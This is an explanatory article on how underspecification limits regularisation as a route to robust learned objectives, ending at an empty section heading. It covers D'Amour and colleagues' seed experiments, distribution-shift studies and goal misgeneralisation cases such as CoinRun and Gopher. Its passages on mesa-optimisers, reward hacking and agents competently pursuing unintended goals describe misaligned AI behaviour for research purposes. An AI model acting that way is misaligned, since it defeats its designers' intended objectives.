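# Underspecification as a limit on regularising learned objectives toward robustness

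## What training data, regularisers and learned objectives are

Machine learning derives a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. The examples often fit more than one rule. For example, a new clerk in a post room might learn the job by watching a colleague for a week. Every invoice that week comes in a brown envelope, nothing else does, and the colleague puts each one in the tray for the accounts department. The clerk could learn either "invoices go to accounts" or "brown envelopes go to accounts", because both rules would have sorted the week's post without a mistake. When an invoice comes in a white envelope on Monday, only the first rule sends it to accounts.

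A trained system can end up in the clerk's position. Regularisation is a family of techniques that build a preference for some rules over others into training. Researchers developed it to keep systems from memorising their examples, and some have since hoped that it could also keep a system to its designers' purpose when conditions change.

### Loss, held-out cases and two distributions

A neural network starts out as a function full of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs miss the right answers. For a function f and n training cases, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, the training loss is the average

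L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the charge for a single miss, for instance the squared distance between output and answer. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent: work out which change in the weights reduces the loss fastest, take a small step that way, repeat.

Low training loss is weak evidence on its own that a function will do well on new cases, because a flexible enough function can memorise any set of answers, even random ones. So engineers hold some cases back and score the finished function on those, which gives its held-out performance. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that the held-out cases had no part in shaping the function, so the average loss over them is a fair estimate of its average loss on further cases of the same kind. The estimate assumes that training cases and test cases come independently from a single distribution, meaning one range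 of situations with one set of frequencies.

The training distribution is the range of cases that the training data comes from, and the deployment distribution is the range of cases that the system meets in use. When the two differ, according to the same chapter, training performance implies nothing about performance in use without an assumption about how the distributions relate. The clerk could sort five hundred more letters from that week perfectly using either rule.

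The clerk's rule is a predictor. It takes an input and gives an answer, and that answer does not affect which letter comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its actions change what it meets next. For example, a robot that turns left sees a different room from one that turns right. Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a reward and the procedure searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. The negative of that expected total can serve as L. When conditions change, a predictor may guess wrong about one case, but a policy can act on its wrong guess and carry itself further into situations that training never covered.

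### What a regulariser adds

With a regulariser in place, the procedure minimises

L(f) + λΩ(f)

where Ω is a penalty on some property of the function and λ is a number that sets its strength. At λ = 0 only the fit to the training cases counts. As λ grows, the procedure accepts a worse fit in exchange for a lower penalty. Between two functions with exactly the same L, the penalty decides alone, however small λ is.

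*Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017), a taxonomy of regularisation methods, distinguishes the loss, which compares outputs with the right answers, from the penalty, which may depend on anything except the right answers. An engineer can therefore compute the penalty for unlabelled cases.

In the post room example, a linear model can score each letter as w₁b + w₂v, where b is 1 for a brown envelope and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 for an invoice and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means the accounts tray. In the training week b and v are always equal, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The pair (1, 0) is the envelope rule, (0, 1) is the invoice rule, and infinitely many mixtures lie between and beyond them.

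Weight decay, the classic regulariser, sets Ω to half the sum of the squared weights and so favours small weights. The zero-loss pair with the smallest sum of squares is (½, ½). With a small λ, the procedure ends close to this pair and gives Monday's invoice in its white envelope a score of about one half, which doesn't settle how to classify it. A sparsity penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights, or with the number of weights that differ from zero, and tends to drive many weights to exactly zero. It penalises the envelope rule and the invoice rule equally.

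A preference for flat minima favours weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much. According to Kukačka and colleagues, the original reasoning was that such weights take less information to describe and should therefore generalise better. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a 2021 method, is explicitly designed to find flat minima, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts its history.

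Some regularisers never appear as a term in the formula. Early stopping ends training once held-out performance stops improving, typically before the weights have moved as far as they otherwise would. Gradient descent also favours some solutions even without an added regulariser. According to the survey *Deep learning* (2021), for linear functions with a squared loss it converges to the zero-loss solution nearest its starting weights, which is the solution with the smallest weights if it starts at zero. In the post room example, a start at (0, 0) leads to (½, ½) again. A start at (0.6, 0) leads to (0.8, 0.2), which is mostly the envelope rule, only because of where the weights began.

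The choice of optimiser also affects which solution training finds. In an experiment in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), plain gradient descent and Adam, a variant that adapts its step size, both separated two classes of points without error, but gradient descent converged to the boundary with the widest margin and Adam to a different one.

Such preferences are called inductive biases. In a 1980 passage cited in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training cases. He also showed that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorise. So the clerk and every trained system need some preference in order to generalise.

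Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates how a regulariser can choose among solutions that fit the data equally well. When a high-order polynomial is fitted to points on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients pass through every point, and most of them swing wildly in between. Adding a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1, penalises the coefficients on higher powers of x more heavily. Of the curves that fit perfectly, the straight line has the lowest penalty, so the procedure picks it. If the data do need curves, the polynomial can still use the higher powers, with a larger penalty. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty against a plain 15th-order one and a 2nd-order one, on three problems and a range of data sizes, and the penalised polynomial matched or beat both throughout. The penalty encodes the assumption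 that simple curves are likelier than complicated ones, which was a good assumption for those problems.

### The job regularisation was for

Kukačka and colleagues define regularisation as any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set. They also cite a narrower definition from a standard textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, which is a change meant to lower test error but not training error. Under both definitions, regularisation is meant to reduce overfitting, where a function learns accidents of its particular training cases and does poorly on new ones from the same distribution. The envelope rule isn't overfitted in this sense, because it does perfectly well on new cases as long as they come from that week.

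Regularisation matters less than older textbooks suggested, even for its original purpose of improving generalisation. Kukačka and colleagues report 2017 experiments by Zhang and others in which weight decay and similar techniques were neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

In large language models, weight decay no longer serves mainly as a regulariser. Pretraining often passes over its enormous dataset only once, and Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, say that weight decay's main role there is to keep optimisation stable and help it converge. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, make a stronger claim. They argue that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser in modern networks, and that it helps only by changing how training unfolds.

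Han and colleagues also found an effect of weight decay that held-out loss does not show. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model at several strengths of weight decay, with 140 tokens of text per parameter. The common default, λ = 0.1, gave the lowest held-out loss, but the model with λ = 0.3 did better after further training on reasoning tasks. A penalty can evidently change what a system will do later while making its test score slightly worse, though not necessarily in a direction anyone wants.

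A generic regulariser is a penalty that uses no information about what the designers want or about the deployment distribution. Examples include penalties that favour small weights, sparse weights or flat minima. An informed penalty does use such information, for example by discouraging a system from deviating from a model that people already trust.

### Objectives inside a system and objectives read into it

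The intended objective is what the designers want the system to pursue, in deployment as well as training. The learned objective is what the trained system actually pursues. "Pursues" can mean two different things.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition. The network it produces usually need not be one, but could be if running its own search helps it do the task. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the objective that steers its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the loss or the reward, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that produced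 good scores. It can therefore differ from the reward even if the reward expresses the designers' wishes perfectly.

In the other sense of "pursues", a system can pursue an objective without having one inside it. An observer infers an objective that would account for the system's behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective. They point out that one can attribute such an objective even to a system that optimises nothing. For example, one can credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, though it does no search and keeps water in the bottle only because people designed it to.

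Their maze example shows why it matters whether an agent has an internal objective or only habits. The agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" call for the same behaviour in every training maze. In a new maze, the doors are blue and there are scattered red objects that aren't doors. If the agent plans its routes by an internal objective, it will head efficiently for whatever that objective happens to be. Researchers call competent pursuit of the wrong thing in such conditions goal misgeneralisation. If the agent has only habits that worked in the training mazes, then "it wants to reach doors" was an observer's summary of its behaviour there and may not predict what it does in the new maze, where it might just bump into walls.

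A learned objective may be of either kind, whereas a mesa-objective is always represented. Telling the two kinds apart in a real network is hard. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the field had no precise general definition of an optimiser and only limited ways to look inside networks. Inferring an objective from behaviour also requires a wide enough range of behaviour, and behaviour in the red-doored mazes can't distinguish an objective of reaching doors from one of reaching red things.

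Regularisers may also affect whether a represented objective arises at all. Hubinger and colleagues class penalties on the weights as an explicit bias towards simplicity. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze. A training procedure that favours short descriptions could therefore favour a network that searches, and with it a mesa-objective, even when the training set contains a single maze. They offer this as a hypothesis, which if correct would make it harder to use simplicity as a safety measure.

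### Why people expected it to help

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training data, and a learned preference for red things looks like another such accident, so a penalty that reduces overfitting might also remove the preference. Regularisers might also help by making networks more stable. Kukačka and colleagues describe weight decay as tending to make a network's outputs less extreme and more robust to noise in the input. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies sharpness-aware training to language models, cites work connecting flat minima to better performance across domains. It also cites Lee and Yoon (2025), who found that policies with a flatter reward, meaning one that changes little as the weights change, are more robust to uncertainty about actions, states and the reward itself.

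Uncertainty about the reward is closest to what designers worry about, which is that the reward they wrote may differ from the one they meant. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that, for a broad class of regularised training objectives, the resulting policy is exactly the one that does best against a worst-case reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses flatness as a remedy for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in a stated reward.

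Its proof adapts Lee and Yoon's. It shows that if the return barely drops when the weights shift by up to some small amount, it also barely drops when the actions shift by up to roughly that amount multiplied by how strongly the actions respond to the weights. This step requires the policy's actions to follow a bell curve of fixed width around a mean.

This guarantee holds for small displacements around behaviour that training has already scored. The blue door is a different kind of change. An agent that heads for red things will walk past it, even if the agent is very steady under small disturbances to its movements.

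## Underspecification: predictors that score alike and behave differently

The clerk's two rules tie because both sort the week's post without a mistake. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022; preprint November 2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such ties are common in practical machine learning and are a key reason why systems that test well go wrong in use.

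### The set of near-optimal predictors

Their definition applies to a pipeline, the whole procedure that people follow to train and validate a predictor. Suppose a pipeline could return any predictor in some set F, and let R(f) be the average loss of f over the training distribution, which is what held-out testing estimates. Some of these predictors come so close to the lowest achievable loss, R_min, that nobody would prefer one to another on that score. They form the set

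F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. The pipeline is underspecified when it could return many distinct members of F*. In the post room, F* contains the envelope rule, the invoice rule and every mixture of the two with zero loss.

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so counting weight settings would exaggerate the degree of underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside the training distribution.

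D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a predictor must use a misleading feature to get the best score on the training distribution. One of their examples is ink marks on medical images. Suppose doctors draw on the skin beside the moles that worry them most. If the ink carries information about the diagnosis that the mole's appearance lacks, the most accurate predictor for these photographs has to use the ink, and its poor performance in a clinic where doctors don't mark the skin is a structural failure. If the ink only repeats what the mole already shows, the pipeline is underspecified, because a predictor that ignores the ink scores as well as one that relies on it, and both are in F*.

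A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a numerical example of a structural failure. Each item has a shape, which predicts its label with about 85% accuracy, and a colour, which agrees with the label at a rate the experimenter sets. When that rate was 98%, ordinary training produced a predictor that relied on colour. It scored nearly 99% on the training items but only 14% on test items whose colours mostly pointed to the wrong label. A predictor that used only shape scored near 85% on both the training and test items. The two predictors were therefore not tied in training, where the shape-only predictor's accuracy was about 14 points lower.

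This difference affects how strong a regulariser needs to be. In the simulation, a penalty on the use of colour would have to outweigh those 14 points. When the pipeline is merely underspecified, even a weak penalty can select the intended predictor, provided it favours that predictor over the others.

### A worked case: forecasting an epidemic

Underspecification doesn't require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. A population of N people consists of S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average length of an infection in days. The numbers change according to

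dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this rate but not the individual values of β and D. A fast-spreading disease with short infections can produce the same early curve as a slower-spreading disease with long ones.

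The later course depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects in total while nearly everyone is still susceptible. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(βDS), and integrate from a start at which S ≈ N and I ≈ 0:

I = N − S + (N/βD) ln(S/N)

Infections peak when S has fallen to N/(βD), because each infected person then infects exactly one other on average. Substituting that value gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

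I/N = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

Suppose that the early data show growth of 0.1 per day, which means that cases double about once a week. Two of the many pairs that fit are:

| Length of infection D | Transmission rate β | Early growth β − 1/D | βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.30 per day | 0.1 per day | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 20 days | 0.15 per day | 0.1 per day | 3.0 | 30.0% |

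In a city of a million people, the first pair forecasts 63,000 people infected at once and the second forecasts 300,000. Held-out days from the same early weeks would not help choose between them.

A penalty on squared size would break the tie, but the result depends on which parameters are used to write the model. If the parameters are β and D, the smallest sum of squares that keeps the growth rate at 0.1 has D at about one day, and the forecast peak is under half of one per cent. If they are β and the recovery rate 1/D, the smallest sum has a recovery rate of zero, so nobody recovers and eventually the whole city is infected at once. Doctors' records of how long patients stay infectious would settle the matter, because they fix D, and the growth rate then fixes β.

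### Retraining with a different random seed

Nobody can list F* for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training cases. An engineer has no reason to prefer one seed to another. If behaviour that matters in use changes with the seed, the rest of the pipeline has not determined it.

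They then compared the resulting models using stress tests, which measure something other than average performance on the training distribution. Some tests use shifted data, some score subgroups separately, and some change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. On ordinary held-out photographs, the models had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On pixelated photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Two models one standard deviation either side of that mean would score 17.3% and 22.1%, but would look equivalent to an engineer who had tested them only on ordinary photographs. The test set has 50,000 images, so random variation in which images it contains would account for a standard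 deviation of only about 0.2 points.

D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that a good score on one kind of corruption was also a poor guide to the score on another. An engineer who chose the best of the 50 predictors on pixelated images could not count on it to do well on blurred ones.

The medical experiments had similar results. The performance of models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more between seeds on a camera type absent from training than their ordinary test scores would suggest. For a classifier of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. D'Amour and Heller also describe models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records contain both physiological information and information that reflects how the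 hospital operates, and how much a model relied on each was underspecified.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. They measured how strongly each fine-tuned model relied on associations involving gender, such as those between gender and occupation. Depending on the seed, this reliance, expressed as a correlation, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on one task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on another. An employer using such a model to screen job applications would want to know how strongly it relied on gender, but could not tell from the ordinary test score.

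D'Amour and colleagues also give an example without neural networks, the polygenic risk score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a score can often use one in place of another and predict about as well, but populations differ in which variants go together. They built 1,000 scores that differed in which neighbouring variants they used, and ranked them by how well they predicted in the original population and again in a different one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the score that predicted best in the original population was therefore only slightly better than choosing one at random for the other population.

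### Several training domains and a shifted validation set

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) did not find the same instability. They assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from new cameras and satellite images from later years, and trained each model at least three times. The standard deviation between repeated runs, averaged over eight of the datasets, was 2.0 points without the shift and 2.6 points with it, which they describe as comparable. The averages of the separate figures in their results table are even closer, at about 2.1 and 2.2.

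They excluded the other two datasets because their shifted scores cover a small subgroup and so naturally vary more. In one, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for all comments and 3.6 for the demographic group with the worst accuracy. The group's small size may well explain part of that difference, but a platform that cares about the group would still face the larger variation.

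Koh and colleagues tentatively suggest that their design explains the result. Each dataset includes training cases from several domains, such as several hospitals, and they chose settings and decided when to stop training using a separate validation set that was also shifted. If they are right, the result fits D'Amour and colleagues' account, because the added domains and the shifted validation set supply information that an ordinary pipeline lacks.

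A small spread between seeds also doesn't mean that training has found the intended predictor. Performance fell under the shift on all ten datasets, and accuracy on the Camelyon17 tissue slides dropped from 93.2% to 70.3%. Repeated runs can agree because the same inductive bias leads them all to the same unintended solution, so seed experiments can show that a pipeline is underspecified but can't rule it out. In the post room, every run of gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at (½, ½), so changing the order of the letters would reveal no disagreement.

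### When held-out accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more regularity than one would expect from the seed experiments. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

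On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variance for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and tested on a new set that other researchers had collected in the same way. It accounted for 98.4% for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years. The models generally did worse on the shifted data, but by an amount predictable from their held-out scores.

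Miller and colleagues also varied regularisation, model size and the optimiser, and the models stayed on the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift, with better settings raising both. For these shifts, a generic regulariser helped under changed conditions only to the extent that it raised held-out accuracy. Wildlife photographs were an exception, where the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning seemed to affect the relationship itself.

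These lines are compatible with most of what the seed experiments found. R² measures how well the line fits models whose accuracies range from poor to excellent, whereas the 50 ImageNet models all had nearly the same held-out accuracy. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained. If the shifted accuracies of a varied collection of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the models still typically miss the line by 20 × √0.01 = 2 points, which is close to the 2.4 points on pixelated images. This calculation is only a rough guide, since the published R² values are for the stretched axes. The line can help an engineer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not between two models with the same held-out score.

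Miller and colleagues propose a simple mathematical model of why the lines appear. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space of d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a, multiplies their width by c, and pushes their centres in a random direction that has nothing to do with the classifier. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit transform, they prove that

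Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (a/c) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that the classifier uses, so the push has little effect on its answers. The proof fails if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. It also fails if the classifiers have learned from data that contain information about the shift.

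Changing the doors from red to blue, unlike a random push, alters the feature on which the two tied objectives differ. This can happen even if nobody intended harm.

The linear relationship also fails to hold on some real data. On Camelyon17, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so both the random seed and differences between kinds of model contribute to it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, reduced the variation but did not remove it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as Miller and colleagues' theoretical model predicts.

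Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, replied that studies of this kind can miss cases where better held-out accuracy goes with worse accuracy on shifted data. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 predictors. The networks had similar held-out accuracy but different accuracy on shifted data, as one would expect from underspecification. Within almost every network, however, changing the length of training raised one accuracy and lowered the other. The pattern was clearer with a method that deliberately trains varied predictors.

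When Teney and colleagues kept only the predictors trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. The points formed a vertical line, with the same held-out accuracy but many different accuracies under shift, which is the usual sign of underspecification. They also found inverse relationships, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. They call the cause of these relationships misspecification, which corresponds to structural failure, where the training score rewards reliance on a feature that is misleading elsewhere.

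Some apparent ties may therefore be small conflicts, in which the predictor that does best after the shift scores slightly worse before it. Always keeping the model with the highest held-out score will discard that predictor. On Camelyon17 the differences in held-out accuracy were narrow, so many of these predictors would still count as tied under a modest ε. A generous ε is therefore better for finding candidates than requiring an exact tie, which is too strict.

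### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on much broader data might distinguish between predictors that score alike on a small dataset, since the extra data may include situations in which they disagree, but the evidence is mixed. D'Amour and Heller report that an image model pretrained on 300 million images varied across fine-tuning seeds in much the same way as the 50 smaller models. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted satellite images but left the models on the same line relating the two. For wildlife photographs it changed the relationship, and they conjecture that the variety of camera angles in ImageNet helped the models handle new cameras. On Camelyon17 it did not make shifted accuracy any more predictable. These results suggest that pretraining helps when its data happen to contain the relevant variation, and that quantity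 alone is not enough.

More recent work on larger models has examined shortcuts, features that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports results for two models that handle both images and text, with 11 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a growing share of examples where a shortcut misleads. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on examples with types of shortcut that were absent from the fine-tuning, but less accurate on ordinary examples. The loss suggests that some of their accuracy on ordinary examples had come from shortcuts, which makes this look more like a structural conflict than a tie.

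Reward models learn from human preferences to score another system's answers, and those scores are used as the reward in training that system. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that the reward models it studied, which score answers about images, had learned shortcuts based on patterns in the text alone. These shortcuts worked well on held-out cases and poorly on shifted ones. Changing the training method raised average accuracy over six shifted conditions from 68.1% to 78.5%.

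Both experiments compare training data or methods, so they don't measure how much large models with equal scores would differ between seeds. The reward model results do show that a shortcut can enter the training signal itself. A system trained on such a reward could score highly for text that reads well, regardless of what the image shows.

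## When the tied solutions are objectives

A reward can be correct in every training situation and still fit two objectives equally well. When conditions change, a system that learned the wrong one can keep every skill it gained in training and use them to bring about something its designers did not want.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an agent in a simulated landscape full of obstacles. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode, and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had a bot partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This was a failure of capability with fairly mild consequences, since an agent that does nothing or moves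 at random usually ends with a total reward of 0 or 1. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own past reward.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

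A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward throughout training, however varied the obstacles were.

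The test moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds, so retraining with new seeds would not have exposed the tie. Training also included a small entropy bonus, a generic regulariser that rewards a policy for varying its actions. The bonus did not prevent the failure, but the experiment was not a test of regularisation, and the settings list only one strength.

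An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by treating the coin as invisible, and found that their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it hit the coin only by accident.

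Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. An agent that always ran to the right would still have collected the coin in at least 98% of the levels, so the two objectives were still nearly tied. The small difference in reward was nevertheless enough to change what the agent learned. In the replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in a level.

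A little variation isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. When they retrained it with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, it still used location as a guide until that region was quite large.

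They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the inductive bias of the network and its training method. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have got the wrong objective.

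### A language model that asks for the value of 6

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

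Gopher produced the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", then answered 8 once the user had replied that 6 was 6. The prompt also instructed Gopher to give the value once all the variables were known, but it did not follow that instruction here.

The objectives "ask only for what is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering" fit the ten dialogues equally well. Gopher could still do arithmetic and ask the user questions in the new case, so this counts as goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition. The instance is mild, but it shows that a few examples in a prompt can leave objectives tied, just as 100,000 game levels can.

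### What behaviour reveals about a reward

The underlying problem is older than these experiments. In 2000 Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, assuming the agent behaves optimally. Behaviour alone rarely determines the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour the observer sees, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

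Shah and colleagues give an example in which an assistant learns to book flights for a traveller called Alice. It assumes that she scores each flight by adding one weight per unit of cost, another per stop and a third for flying at night, then takes the flight with the highest score. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce her past choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. The last two rows of the table add a new choice on which the two sets of weights disagree.

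| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
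| New trip, option A | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New trip, option B | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights fit both past trips perfectly. On the new trip, Alice wants the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night one.

Penalising large weights does not correct the assistant's choice. Suppose the assistant picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, subject to each chosen flight scoring at least one point more than the flights Alice rejected. This margin stops the weights from shrinking to zero. The weights are then about +0.12 for each unit of cost, −0.65 for each stop and +0.46 for flying at night, so the assistant still books the expensive night flight. The flights Alice chose were on average more expensive than the ones she rejected, and more often at night, so under the penalty those two features get some of the credit that belongs to the absence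 of stops.

Some differences between rewards never affect behaviour. If Alice's weights were −2, −10 and −6, she would make the same choices on every trip. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational uncertainty. It is unavoidable, and they argue that it is in some ways superficial. Uncertainty is experimental when two rewards are both consistent with the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other situation, as Alice's weights and the assistant's would. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose which environments to watch the agent in can eliminate experimental uncertainty.

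Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between rewards the data can't reveal, even with unlimited data, and which ones a given use of the reward can tolerate. Uncertainty does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Four changes to a reward leave the best policies in training as they were, but only two of them are sure to stay harmless when the environment changes:

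| Change to the reward | Effect on the best policies after a shift |
|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | None |
| Add potential shaping | None, if the discount stays the same |
| Move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | Can matter if the probabilities change |
| Change the reward for a step that could not happen in training | Can matter if the step becomes possible |

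Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole route from a starting state s₀, the additions cancel in pairs:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

Every route from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

Moving reward between results, by contrast, can change what an agent does when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal probability. A reward of 4 for each result has the same average as a reward of 8 for one and 0 for the other, so both make the action equally attractive. If the environment changes so that the zero-reward result happens nine times in ten, the average stays at 4 for the even reward but falls to 0.8 for the uneven one, and an agent with the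 uneven reward may stop taking the action.

CoinRun illustrates the last row of the table. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end had the same value in every episode. They would differ only if the agent could reach the end and the coin was somewhere else. The tie remained even though the agent received the reward itself, whereas an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning sees only behaviour.

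Even multiplying a reward by a positive number can change the learned policy when training includes a regulariser. With an entropy bonus of fixed strength, doubling the reward halves the relative weight of the bonus, so the policy becomes less random. The scale of the reward still doesn't indicate which of two tied objectives the designers meant.

### A theorem about tied objectives

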